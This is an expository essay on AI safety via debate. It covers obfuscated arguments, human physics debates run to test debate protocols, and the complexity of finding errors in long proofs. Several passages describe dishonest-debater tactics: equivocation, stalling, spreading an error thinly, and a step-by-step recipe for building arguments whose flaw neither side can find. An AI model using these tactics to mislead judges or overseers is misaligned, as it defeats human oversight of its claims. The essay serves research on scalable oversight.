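Their first bounds concern circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. If a circuit with s gates solves the problem, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, which takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads Bob's message and three more bits, which are Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.

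In the running example, a circuit that tests whether all 6,561 leaves are true needs 6,560 gates, each of which outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true. The judge reads 16 bits in total, 13 of which only identify the gate. The judge's main task is to check the other three, and if one of them is a leaf, reading it may take a person a minute of thought.

A different procedure does slightly better here. The debaters start at the top gate and walk down the circuit, and at each gate one of them points to the input that supports their side. The judge reads the path and the leaf at the end. A circuit for the example can be 13 gates deep, so the judge reads 14 bits.

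No procedure can work with fewer than 13 bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, could reach fewer than 2^ℓ different places. If the verdict can depend on any of the 6,561 leaves, the judge must be able to reach all of them. Allowing the judge to choose bits at random and to be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

Their main theorem extends the result to everything that debate can efficiently decide:

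PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

Here DQC(f) is the debate query complexity of the problem f, and n is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length given to the solver, which is the same for all inputs of a given length. To prove one direction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from an ordinary debate, in which the judge might have to read everything. They then have Alice write out the judge's computation, gate by gate, and Bob point to any gate that she got wrong, so the judge only has to check one step of the computation. For the other direction, a judge who reads so few bits can only ever visit a polynomial number of places, so a table of reasonable size can describe everything the judge might do. This table serves as the hint.

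These counts cover only what the judge reads, and they still assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge who needs to read only 16 bits is no better off if Bob would need 40,000 years to write 13 of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the logarithmic count still holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### When the readable version is too long to write

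Doubly-efficient debate limits the debaters' computing power, but the prover has to write out every step in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers cases where this is impractical. For instance, an AI system may have learned a quick and reliable rule of thumb from millions of examples. It can apply the rule in one step, but a justification that people could follow might have to go through the examples.

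The post accepts the objection that a human-readable version must always exist, since the AI system's reasoning and human judgement are both computations, and one kind of computer can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But it points out that a polynomial can be enormous. If the readable version takes t^100 steps where the AI system takes t, it will be too long for anyone to write.

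The post therefore adds a second oracle alongside the human-judgement oracle, which answers questions that people can settle. The new oracle represents the AI system's learned judgement and can answer every question the human oracle can, and more. Both can now also answer "I don't know". Each question to the AI oracle can be broken down into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

The running example fits this model if we group its four levels into two. Suppose the AI system reaches its conclusion in 81 steps, and each of those takes 81 human-readable steps to justify. The full readable version then has 81 × 81 = 6,561 steps. The prover first writes only its own 81 steps, and the opponent points to one. The prover then writes the 81 readable steps that justify it, the opponent points to one of those, and the judge checks only that step. The prover writes 162 steps in total instead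 of 6,561.

Each added level increases the number of steps the prover can leave out. With k levels of t steps each, the prover writes about k × t steps, while the full version has t^k. For four levels of 1,000 steps, the prover writes about 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

The opponent can go wrong in its first choice, but its second is safe, because people can judge all 81 steps on display and the opponent can predict their answers well enough to find the wrong one. To choose among the first 81, however, the opponent has to rely on the AI oracle. If the oracle can answer the questions, the opponent compares the oracle's answers with the prover's and finds the error, just as the second bookkeeper would. But a dishonest prover can build its argument from questions that the oracle answers with "I don't know", and write "yes" or "no" beside each of them anyway. One of these answers may be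 false without either debater knowing which, and an example based on factoring large numbers shows that a prover can construct such an argument with little computation.

This couldn't happen in the single-oracle version, where a person could answer every question and both debaters could predict the answer. Here the opponent can find the wrong step only by expanding the prover's 81 steps into their readable versions, one at a time. In the worst case it has to write all 6,561 steps, so the recursion saves no work. If the opponent instead guesses which step is wrong, it guesses correctly in one of every 81 debates on average, and the dishonest prover wins the rest.

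## When neither side can find the flaw

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to that number. Factoring gives the simplest example of an obfuscated argument, because a computer can quickly prove that a large number has factors without finding any of them.

### A number with 6,561 possible factors

Suppose a prover claims that 40,069,027 is prime, which means that only 1 and the number itself divide it. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 6,330. The prover can support the claim by ruling out every factor from 2 to 6,562. This range goes slightly past the square root so that it contains exactly 6,561 candidates, the number of leaves in the running example. The prover splits them into nine intervals of 729 numbers and claims that none contains a factor. Three more rounds of splitting produce leaves such as "4,999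 does not divide 40,069,027", which the judge can settle with one division.

The opponent can refute the claim at the top without checking any interval. By a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, if an odd number n is prime, then dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 40,069,027 the remainder is 28,485,045, so the number is not prime. The opponent can compute this remainder without writing out the full power of two by building it up through repeated squaring and keeping only the remainder each time, which takes 25 squarings. Some numbers that aren't prime also pass Fermat's test, so in practice people use a stricter version called the Miller–Rabin test and repeat it until the chance of a mistake is negligible.

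Both sides now know that at least one of the nine intervals contains a factor, but they can't tell from the test which one. It is the seventh, from 4,376 to 5,104, because 40,069,027 = 5,003 × 8,009. An opponent who doesn't know this can only descend at random, with a 1 in 6,561 chance of success. With a number this small, though, a computer can try all 6,561 divisions in a fraction of a second and identify the false leaf.

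### The same argument about RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company made by multiplying two secret primes and published as a challenge. RSA encryption, which protects many online systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring such numbers. A laptop can run the Miller–Rabin test on RSA-2048 in well under a second, but the number's square root has 309 digits, so the opponent can't try every candidate factor.

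With nine intervals per split, the prover reaches single candidates after 323 splits. Each split takes only simple arithmetic, and the prover writes just 2,907 subclaims in total. The opponent has to pick the right interval 323 times in a row, and an opponent who could do that reliably would have factored the number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the prover has turned an easy question into subproblems that neither side can solve.

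In Barnes and Christiano's version, the prover picks a number X and makes two subclaims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The prover chooses X so that, as far as either side can tell, the two subclaims are about equally likely to be false. The honest opponent replies with the result of a primality test and a proof that the test works, and concludes that one of the subclaims must be wrong.

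The prover can also reply that it can't tell which step of the opponent's proof is wrong, but that one of them must be, because its own argument is sound. However far the two sides expand their arguments, the dispute ends at a leaf that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The honest side's leaves are always correct and the dishonest side's almost always are, so the judge would have to check an enormous number of them to notice the difference.

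Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest side could explain that a mistake in the test's proof would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the prover's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there isn't one, even though the opponent's failure to find a factor is no evidence that none exists. A judge could also learn to recognize and reject arguments of this type. But Barnes and Christiano worry that other arguments may be harder to tell apart, and they note that mathematicians have sometimes accepted wrong proofs for years.

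### Whether factoring is still hard

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is because decades of searching have not produced a fast method for ordinary computers. AI became part of that search in 2026.

The published results have not much changed how hard it appears to be to factor large numbers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics chips to factor a 270-digit number in September. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, the year's records came from faster engineering, not new mathematics. The site estimates that RSA-2048 would still be about 35 billion times harder to factor with the same method. In November, rumours spread that an AI company could factor large numbers quickly. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked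 RSA* (2026) identifies a set of AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source. The papers proved how long an existing factoring method takes without relying on the usual unproven assumptions, but did not make it faster.

Unpublished results give more reason for doubt. On December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the methods affected and saw no immediate threat to the public. They said that the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers do not share the weaknesses, and urged a faster move to them. RSA is one of the older methods the new standards are meant to replace, so it may be among those affected, although nothing public confirms this.

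If somebody finds a fast way to factor, the opponent can factor RSA-2048 and point to the false interval. The example would then stop working, but obfuscated arguments in other subjects would not be affected.

### Debating physics in front of laypeople

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 to see whether honesty wins debates in practice. People who knew physics well played the AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other tried to win with a wrong one. The judges knew much less physics, and the team wanted them to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

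The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that weight of water. Barnes and Christiano's later debates included problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

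At first, debaters took turns writing free text, and workers from an online task marketplace judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when these judges spent about an hour on them. The team later went back to online workers, but accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument without already knowing the answer.

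The free-text debates rarely narrowed to one point. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject by asking another. The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

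The team's example is a small version of the prime-counting debate. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Two rounds later, the debaters disagree only about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10.

### Tricks that new rules could stop

Debating in rounds made it harder to dodge a question but easier to exploit ambiguous words. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If the honest side disputed the increase in displacement, the dishonest side used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice. If the honest side disputed the spill, the dishonest side used it to mean the ice together with the air. Each step was defensible under one meaning, but no single meaning made both steps true.

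The team's solution was cross-examination. One can save a copy of an AI debater at the moment it makes a statement, and later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. If it answers consistently, the honest side attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If it doesn't, the honest side quotes the contradiction to the judge. Nobody can copy a human debater, so some human versions went back to an earlier round when an answer came as a surprise, and others would bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

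Barnes and Christiano list several other tricks and the rules that stopped them. A dishonest debater could make claims that were all true but together suggested something false. The new rules let the honest side turn the debate to whether the claims supported the answer. A debater could also stall by returning to the same pointless question whenever it was its turn to choose the topic. Under the new rules, a debater lost a small part of its score each time it chose the topic. Barnes told the podcast host Filan in an interview that this favours honesty because a debater who knows where the real mistake is can lose points several times and win them all back by exposing it, while one who is only stalling never gets them back.

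Barnes and Christiano scored the debaters' probabilities with a rule that penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks the debater whose figure was closer to the outcome, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. If each debater's score is instead the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

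Another change helped when the honest side knew that one of two claims was false but not which. Giving each a 50% chance separately would wrongly suggest a 25% chance that both were true. Under the new rule, debaters state the chance that the second claim is true assuming the first is, and here that chance is zero. The honest side can then say exactly what it knows, but it still can't tell the judge which claim to check.

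### The trick that remained

This last difficulty had already come up by accident in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side knew that, ignoring friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply a higher pressure in one of the pipes, which should make the water squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but couldn't find the faulty step.

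By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. They published examples for the iceberg, train track and ball questions. They saw no easy way to find the flaws other than checking every step, and at the early splits they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake. Paying to choose the topic doesn't help an honest debater in this position, because the rule rewards only debaters who know where to look.

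A judge who distrusted every long argument would reject honest ones too. In one honest argument about three icebergs, Barnes and Christiano wrote more than 20 steps and reached a leaf in only one branch. They expected the honest side to lose if the judge ruled on one particular step. To avoid that, the honest side would have had to restructure that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the air.

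The disagreements at the leaves were also very small. In the honest arguments of around 30 steps, the widest gap was between about 100% and 96%. Suppose the honest side gives a leaf 99.9% and the other side gives it 96%. Under the logarithmic score, a judge should prefer the honest figure only if at least 98.9% sure of the leaf. Yet if 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 29%.

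The judge can't solve the problem with a rule about who wins when nobody finds a flaw. If the prover wins, a dishonest prover can get a false claim accepted by making its argument long enough. If the opponent wins, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long honest argument by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge would need a reason to believe that the opponent would have found any flaw that existed, and the honest side may be unable to show this.

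It is unclear how often this would happen. Barnes told Filan that the team had made a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that people could get good at producing them. But Barnes said the team had not robustly shown this by experiment or systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the experiments suggest that debates may tend towards obfuscation in some settings. The accident with the water pipes supports that view, but it is only one case, and the same person was on both sides.

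### A recipe for hiding an error from oneself

A prover can produce such an argument without knowing where its own mistake is. Barnes and Christiano describe the method roughly as follows:

1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help to support the answer even if it were actually false.
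4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. Then defend each of these two statements in the same way.

Formal logic shows why this works. Let F be a false claim that the prover wants to defend, and let A be an unrelated statement with a 50% chance of being true. The prover asserts A and also A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"), which is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, only the first assertion is wrong if A is false, and only the second is wrong if A is true. Anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which assertion is wrong.

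The prover then defends A with another coin-toss statement, B, by asserting B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It defends A ⇒ F in the same way with a statement C. Of the resulting four assertions, exactly one is false:

| If this is the case | the false assertion is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

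If A, B and C are independent, each assertion has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further level doubles the number of assertions and halves that chance. After 13 levels there are 8,192 leaves, each with about a 0.01% chance of being false. At each split, the prover only has to choose a statement and write two lines.

The facts about A, B and C determine where the mistake ends up, but the prover never looks them up. Knowing them would not help it, because an opponent with the same knowledge could follow the false assertions down to the leaf. The method therefore works best with statements that neither side can settle. In the factoring argument, "there is no prime factor below X" is such a statement, because the prover chooses X to make it about as likely to be true as false.

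A prover can also spread an error thinly across many steps. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, both debaters know the total number of items of some kind in a long list. They can count short stretches exactly but can only estimate long ones. The dishonest debater overstates the total by a small number, k, and adjusts its estimates for the two halves to match, so that each is too high by about k/2 on average. It does the same at every later split. By the time the stretches are short enough to count, the average excess per stretch is usually much less than one item, so its figure for any given stretch is probably correct. The opponent knows the total is wrong but has no reason to choose one half over the other.

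### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination extends the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues to a larger class called NEXP, where even a proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected real systems to have. They hoped AI systems would have compact ways of thinking about enormous arguments and could spell out only the disputed parts for the judge.

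The physics debates convinced them that this hope was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie. He writes a single proof, which Arthur checks in polynomial time. MA is like NP, except that Arthur may toss coins to help him decide, with a small chance of error.

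If the opponent can find flaws reliably only by going through every step, somebody has to write the whole argument down, and a polynomial-time debater can write or read only a polynomial number of steps. An argument of that length is a written proof of the kind Arthur checks. Barnes and Christiano note that elaborate debate rules then add little, because both debaters could write out their full arguments and an AI model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step.

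In the factoring example, the MA limit gives the right answer. The judge accepts the proof that RSA-2048 has factors because it is short enough to check in full, and does not accept the argument that it has none because that argument is too long. However, the judge also can't accept true conclusions that have no short argument a layperson could check.

Barnes and Christiano think there are many such conclusions. An expert is often justified in being 90% confident of something, but can much less often write, in a reasonable time, an argument that gives a layperson the same confidence. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. An argument for a layperson can't rely on those concepts or that experience, and it may be so long and unfamiliar that the expert could no longer spot a mistake in it.

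A rule of thumb that an AI system learned from its training data raises the same difficulty. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described how the system might defend such a rule in a debate. It could claim that the rule worked well on each half of the data and invite the opponent to dispute either half. But neither debater remembers how the rule performed on each example, so an opponent who suspects that the rule is bad can't tell which half to dispute.

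Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find any flaw. Or they could find a reason to trust what a system has learned from data without having to justify each conclusion in a debate.

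## How hard it is to find an error that must exist

In the debate about RSA-2048, the opponent knows that the prover has dismissed a real factor and could check any candidate with a single division, but can't find the factor. Complexity theorists call such a task a total search problem. Every input has at least one solution, and proposed solutions are quick to check, but finding one may be hard.

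*How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP* (Thapen, 2025) gives the standard definition of TFNP, short for "total functional NP". It is the class of problems in which a polynomial-time test R(x, y) decides whether y is a solution for the input x, and every x has a solution whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of x.

Factoring a number known to be composite fits this definition. The input is the number, and a solution is any factor other than 1 and the number itself. (To give every input a solution, we can use the word "prime" for prime numbers, since a polynomial-time test can confirm that too.) For 40,069,027, one solution is 5,003. Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2017), in *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions*, name factoring as one of the TFNP problems that researchers believe are hard.

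Researchers usually give evidence that a problem is hard by showing that it is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. But no TFNP problem can be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP, which would mean that every "no" to an NP question also has a short proof. To see why, suppose we could translate the question "can this logical formula be made true?" into a total search problem. The translated problem would have a solution even for a formula that can't be made true, and that solution would be a short proof that it can't. Most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist.

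So they compare total search problems with each other instead. A problem Q reduces to a problem R if a polynomial-time method can turn any input of Q into an input of R, and any solution of R back into a solution of Q. R is then at least as hard as Q, apart from the time the translation takes.

### Five reasons why a solution must exist

Researchers have sorted many total search problems into classes by the theorem that guarantees a solution. Goldberg and Papadimitriou list five. Most of the theorems are about graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by lines, or by arrows if the graph is directed.

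| Class | Why a solution must exist |
|---|---|
| PPP | If there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons share a hole |
| PPA | If one node has an odd number of lines, so does another |
| PPAD | If one node has unequal numbers of arrows in and out, so does another |
| PPADS | The same, but the other node must be unbalanced in the opposite direction |
| PLS | If arrows never lead round in a circle, some node has no arrow out |

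These theorems are easy, and so is the search if someone has drawn the graph. But the graphs in these problems can have 2^n nodes, too many to draw, so the input is a much smaller circuit that computes the neighbours of any given node. The best-known problem in PPAD is finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own.

### The Wrong Proof problem

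TFNP as a whole probably has no hardest problem, so Goldberg and Papadimitriou looked for a single problem that would at least cover all five classes. They chose finding an error in a formal proof.

A formal proof is a list of numbered lines. Each line contains a formula and a reason for it, either that the formula is an axiom or that it follows from certain earlier lines by a stated rule. In the Wrong Proof problem, the input is a circuit that takes an n-bit line number and outputs the formula and reason on that line, so a small circuit can describe a proof of 2^n lines. Two known lines of this proof contain contradictory formulas, A and "not A". The rules never lead from truth to falsehood, so at least one line must be faulty. The task is to output the number of a faulty line.

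If n is 100, the proof is far too long for a computer to read, but checking one suspect line takes a moment. The computer runs the circuit on that line's number and the numbers of the lines it cites, then checks whether the rule applies. Any faulty line counts as a solution, even if the contradiction doesn't depend on it. An opponent who must find a crux has a task at least as hard as finding any faulty line.

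Goldberg and Papadimitriou define PTFNP as the class of problems that reduce to Wrong Proof, and show that it contains all five classes in the table. Their reductions build a proof in two parts. The first correctly proves that a solution exists, for example by the pigeonhole principle. The second dismisses every candidate and concludes that no solution exists. The two parts contradict each other, and the only faulty lines are those that dismiss a real solution, so anyone who finds a faulty line also finds a solution. The prover's argument about 40,069,027 worked like the second part, and its only error was dismissing 5,003.

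A polynomial-time method for Wrong Proof would therefore solve every problem in all five classes. It would also factor RSA-2048, because earlier work in logic implies that factoring belongs to PTFNP too. In this sense, finding an error in a briefly described proof is, in general, at least as hard as factoring.

### Errors in textbook logic

The powerful proof system behind Wrong Proof lets a line define a new function for later lines to use. *The NP Search Problems of Frege and Extended Frege Proofs* (Beckmann and Buss, 2017) studies error search in simpler systems. A Frege proof is the kind found in logic textbooks. Its formulas combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and its only rule is that B follows from A and "if A, then B". An extended Frege proof may also introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a longer formula.

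The input is again an exponentially long proof of a contradiction, but now a black box supplies the symbol at any position. A single formula can also be exponentially long, so to show the judge that an opening bracket has no partner, an opponent might have to present more symbols than anyone could read. Beckmann and Buss avoid this problem by attaching to each bracket the position of its partner. The opponent can then demonstrate any error by pointing to a fixed number of positions.

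Even in this plain logic, error search is at least as hard as every problem in PPP, PPA, PPAD and PPADS. Buss (2015), in *Provably Total Search Problems of Second-Order Bounded Arithmetic*, outlines how a proof can hide a solution. For every candidate, the proof contains a statement that the candidate isn't a solution. It derives the true statements correctly and wrongly labels the false ones as axioms.

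Beckmann and Buss also determined exactly how hard it is to find these errors. A total search problem reduces to finding errors in Frege proofs if a certain logical theory for reasoning with polynomial memory can prove that the problem always has a solution. For extended Frege proofs, the corresponding theory formalises reasoning with exponential time. Thapen places the class for Frege proofs above the standard classes and expects it to contain almost any natural combinatorial problem in TFNP. He thinks it plausible that Wrong Proof is harder still.

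The length of the formulas matters because, if every formula is short enough to evaluate, an opponent can set all the variables to "false" and work out whether any given line is true. Starting from the contradiction at the end, which is false, the opponent can follow false lines backwards until it reaches one that relies on no earlier false line. That line must be faulty, because valid steps from true lines give only true lines. A weaker theory can prove that this search always succeeds, which places the search problem in PLS.

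An opponent who can evaluate every line is much better off than one who faces RSA-2048, but may still have to walk backwards through exponentially many lines to find the error.

### A proof with one hidden error

That walk can be hard to shorten even in resolution, a very simple proof system that many automated theorem provers rely on. In *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds*, Li, Li and Ren (2024) write out a proof that error search in resolution is PLS-complete, meaning it is in PLS and every problem in PLS reduces to it. They describe the result as folklore among specialists.

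Every line of a resolution proof is a clause, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". There are two rules:

- **Resolution:** from "x or y" and "not x, or y", infer "y". If x is false, the first clause gives y, and if x is true, the second does.
- **Weakening:** add alternatives to a clause. From "y", for instance, infer "y or z".

A proof of a contradiction ends in the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can't be true. The input to the search problem also includes values for the variables that make all the starting clauses true. These clauses therefore don't contradict each other, and any proof that they do must contain an error.

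To show that this search is hard, Li, Li and Ren start from a puzzle called Iter, which is PLS-complete. Imagine a row of numbered rooms. Each has a sign that gives either the number of a lower room or the room's own number, which marks a dead end. The sign in the highest room gives a lower number. The task is to find a room whose sign leads straight to a dead end. One must exist, because a visitor who starts in the highest room and follows the signs always moves to a lower number and can't do so forever. (In the full version, signs may also point to higher rooms, and a room with such a sign counts as a solution too.)

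In an example with six rooms, numbered 0 to 5, the signs lead from room 5 to room 4, then to room 1, and then to room 0. Rooms 0, 2 and 3 are dead ends, so the answer is room 1.

The reduction turns each room into one line of a proof. The starting clauses are "x or y" and "not x, or y", which are both true when x and y are true. A dead end becomes the clause "y", which follows from the starting clauses by resolution. Any other room becomes the empty clause. If its sign leads to another room with an empty clause, the line is justified by repeating that room's line, which is a valid weakening that adds nothing. If its sign leads to a dead end, the line's stated justification is a weakening of "x or y", which is an error because weakening can't remove alternatives.

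| Line | Room's sign | Clause | Stated reason | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | y | resolution of the starting clauses | yes |
| 1 | 0 | empty | weakening of "x or y" | no |
| 2 | 2 | y | resolution of the starting clauses | yes |
| 3 | 3 | y | resolution of the starting clauses | yes |
| 4 | 1 | empty | repeats line 1 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | empty | repeats line 4 | yes |

The proof ends in a contradiction, and its only faulty line is line 1, the answer to the puzzle. Writing any line requires reading at most two signs, the room's own and the one in the room it leads to. So if a small circuit computes the signs for 2^100 rooms, a slightly larger one describes a proof of 2^100 lines. A fast method for finding faulty lines would also solve the puzzle.

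The false lines of this proof are easy to spot because they are the ones with an empty clause. The bookkeepers in an earlier example could have used this kind of information to halve their search repeatedly, but halving doesn't work here. Line 0 is true and line 5 is false. Checking lines 2 and 3, which are true, and then line 4, which is false, suggests that the error is in line 4. But line 4 is a correct copy of line 1, which is also false. In the ledger, each running total depended only on the one before it, so there had to be an error between a correct total and a later wrong one, whereas a line of a proof can rely on any earlier line.

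The running example is easier for an opponent who can judge every subclaim, because its tree is only four levels deep. A proof with 2^100 lines can have a chain of false lines nearly as long as the proof.

### When a proof is too short to be right

People can also know that a proof contains an error even when its conclusion is true. The pigeonhole principle is true, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of lines in a resolution proof of it, for n + 1 pigeons and n holes, must grow exponentially with n. If someone offers a resolution proof shorter than Haken's bound allows, it must contain a faulty line.

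Li, Li and Ren mainly study the search for that line, and they show that this search is complete for a class they describe as a randomised version of PLS. For any other formula that has no short resolution proof, the search is at least as hard as every problem in that class, subject to some technical conditions on the sizes involved.

Both this proof and the toy proof certainly contain an error, but only the toy proof has a false conclusion. A judge who learns only that a proof of the pigeonhole principle is too short to be right should stop relying on the proof, without concluding that the principle is false.

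### Written-out proofs are easy to check

All of these problems become easy if someone writes the proof out. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (Fleming, Grosser and colleagues, 2026) restates this for proof systems in general. If the input contains the whole proof, a polynomial-time method can find an error by checking every line. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because polynomial time is relative to the length of the input, and the input to Wrong Proof is a circuit that may be exponentially smaller than the written proof.

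This explains why doubly-efficient debate, in which the prover writes down every step, works under its assumptions. Recursive debate, in which the prover splits a claim only when the discussion reaches it, is meant for arguments too long to write out. The prover then plays the same role as the circuit in Wrong Proof, because it can produce any part of the argument on request but nobody sees the whole. An AI system that can justify any of 2^100 subclaims when asked is, in effect, a short description of a very long argument. So the hardness results apply where recursive debate would be most useful.

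A judge can sometimes avoid the search for an error by asking the prover for a second proof. The logician Jan Krajíček proposed implicit proofs, which have two parts. The first is a circuit that describes a very long proof, and the second is an ordinary written proof that every line of the long proof is correct. The judge needs to check only the written proof. If the long proof contains an error, no valid written proof can exist, so the opponent doesn't have to find the error.

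Some exponentially long proofs do have short certificates of this kind. Fleming and colleagues prove that implicit resolution is equivalent, up to a polynomial change in length, to the proof system G₁. Proofs in G₁ can also use statements of the form "there are values for these variables that make this formula true". Researchers believe G₁ is stronger than extended Frege, which suggests that a judge who insists on certificates could still accept a wide range of arguments.

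But an honest prover may have a long, correct argument without a short proof that it is correct, and the judge would then reject a true claim. This agrees with the limit that Barnes and Christiano reached after the physics debates, since a certificate is a written proof that the judge can check in full.

### How far the hardness results reach

Nobody can be sure that these searches are hard. If P equals NP, polynomial-time methods exist for every problem in TFNP, so a proof that any one of them is hard would prove that P and NP differ. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2017) treats several related statements as conjectures because available methods could neither prove nor refute them. In June 2026, Fleming and colleagues still described the hardness of Iter as a widely held belief.

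New algorithms could overturn some of these conclusions without overturning the rest. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may or may not affect factoring. If someone does find a fast way to factor, there will be one less piece of evidence that Wrong Proof is hard, but the evidence from the five classes will remain. A polynomial-time method for Iter would make it easy to find errors in resolution proofs, but we don't know that it would help with Frege proofs that contain very long formulas. Some hardness assumptions are only that existing polynomial-time methods for a problem can't be made much faster. Refuting one of those would not make any problem discussed here easy.

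The results also concern the worst case. A problem can be PLS-complete even if nearly all the inputs people meet in practice are easy, for instance because most chains of false lines are short. For Wrong Proof, though, anyone can make a hard input by multiplying two large random primes and converting the product, if factoring is as hard as people believe. Goldberg and Papadimitriou also cite a more general result by Hubáček and others, that if some problem in NP is hard on typical inputs, then some total search problem is too.

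Complexity theory can't show whether AI systems would produce hard arguments in a debate. The physics debates are more direct evidence, but a trained system might behave differently from the people in them.

Every step of a formal proof either follows the rules or doesn't. In an everyday argument, people may disagree about whether a step such as "the sample is large enough" is an error, which makes a flaw harder to demonstrate once someone has found it. But everyday arguments also come with clues that the formal problems leave out. For example, a reviewer who remembers that one survey team recorded ages carelessly knows to check that team's age data first.

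## Telling a hidden flaw from a sound argument

When nobody can find the flaw in a long argument, the judge might still be able to tell that the argument is suspect. Barnes and Christiano looked for a way to do this after the physics debates but could not find one.

Suppose the judge hears two debates, each about a tree whose 6,561 leaves must all be true for the argument to hold. One tree is sound, and the other has a single wrong leaf.

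| | Sound argument | Argument with a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The prover's position | the chance of an error is negligible | the chance of an error is negligible |
| The opponent's position | there is an error, but I can't tell where | there is an error, but I can't tell where |
| A leaf checked at random | always right | right 6,560 times in 6,561 |
| The honest side | the prover | the opponent |

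A sign of a hidden flaw is useful only to the extent that it is more common in obfuscated arguments than in sound ones. Suppose 90% of obfuscated arguments are long, but so are 60% of sound arguments about equally hard questions. A judge who thinks an argument is 50% likely to be obfuscated should raise that estimate only to 60% after noticing that the argument is long.

### Length, structure and origin

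Length can suggest a hidden flaw, because a prover who wants to hide an error has to spread the doubt over many steps. But hard questions also need long honest arguments, as the physics debates showed. Some long arguments are also easy to search for errors, as Barnes pointed out in a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about a newer debate procedure, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). For example, mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed step in the proof of a primality test is right.

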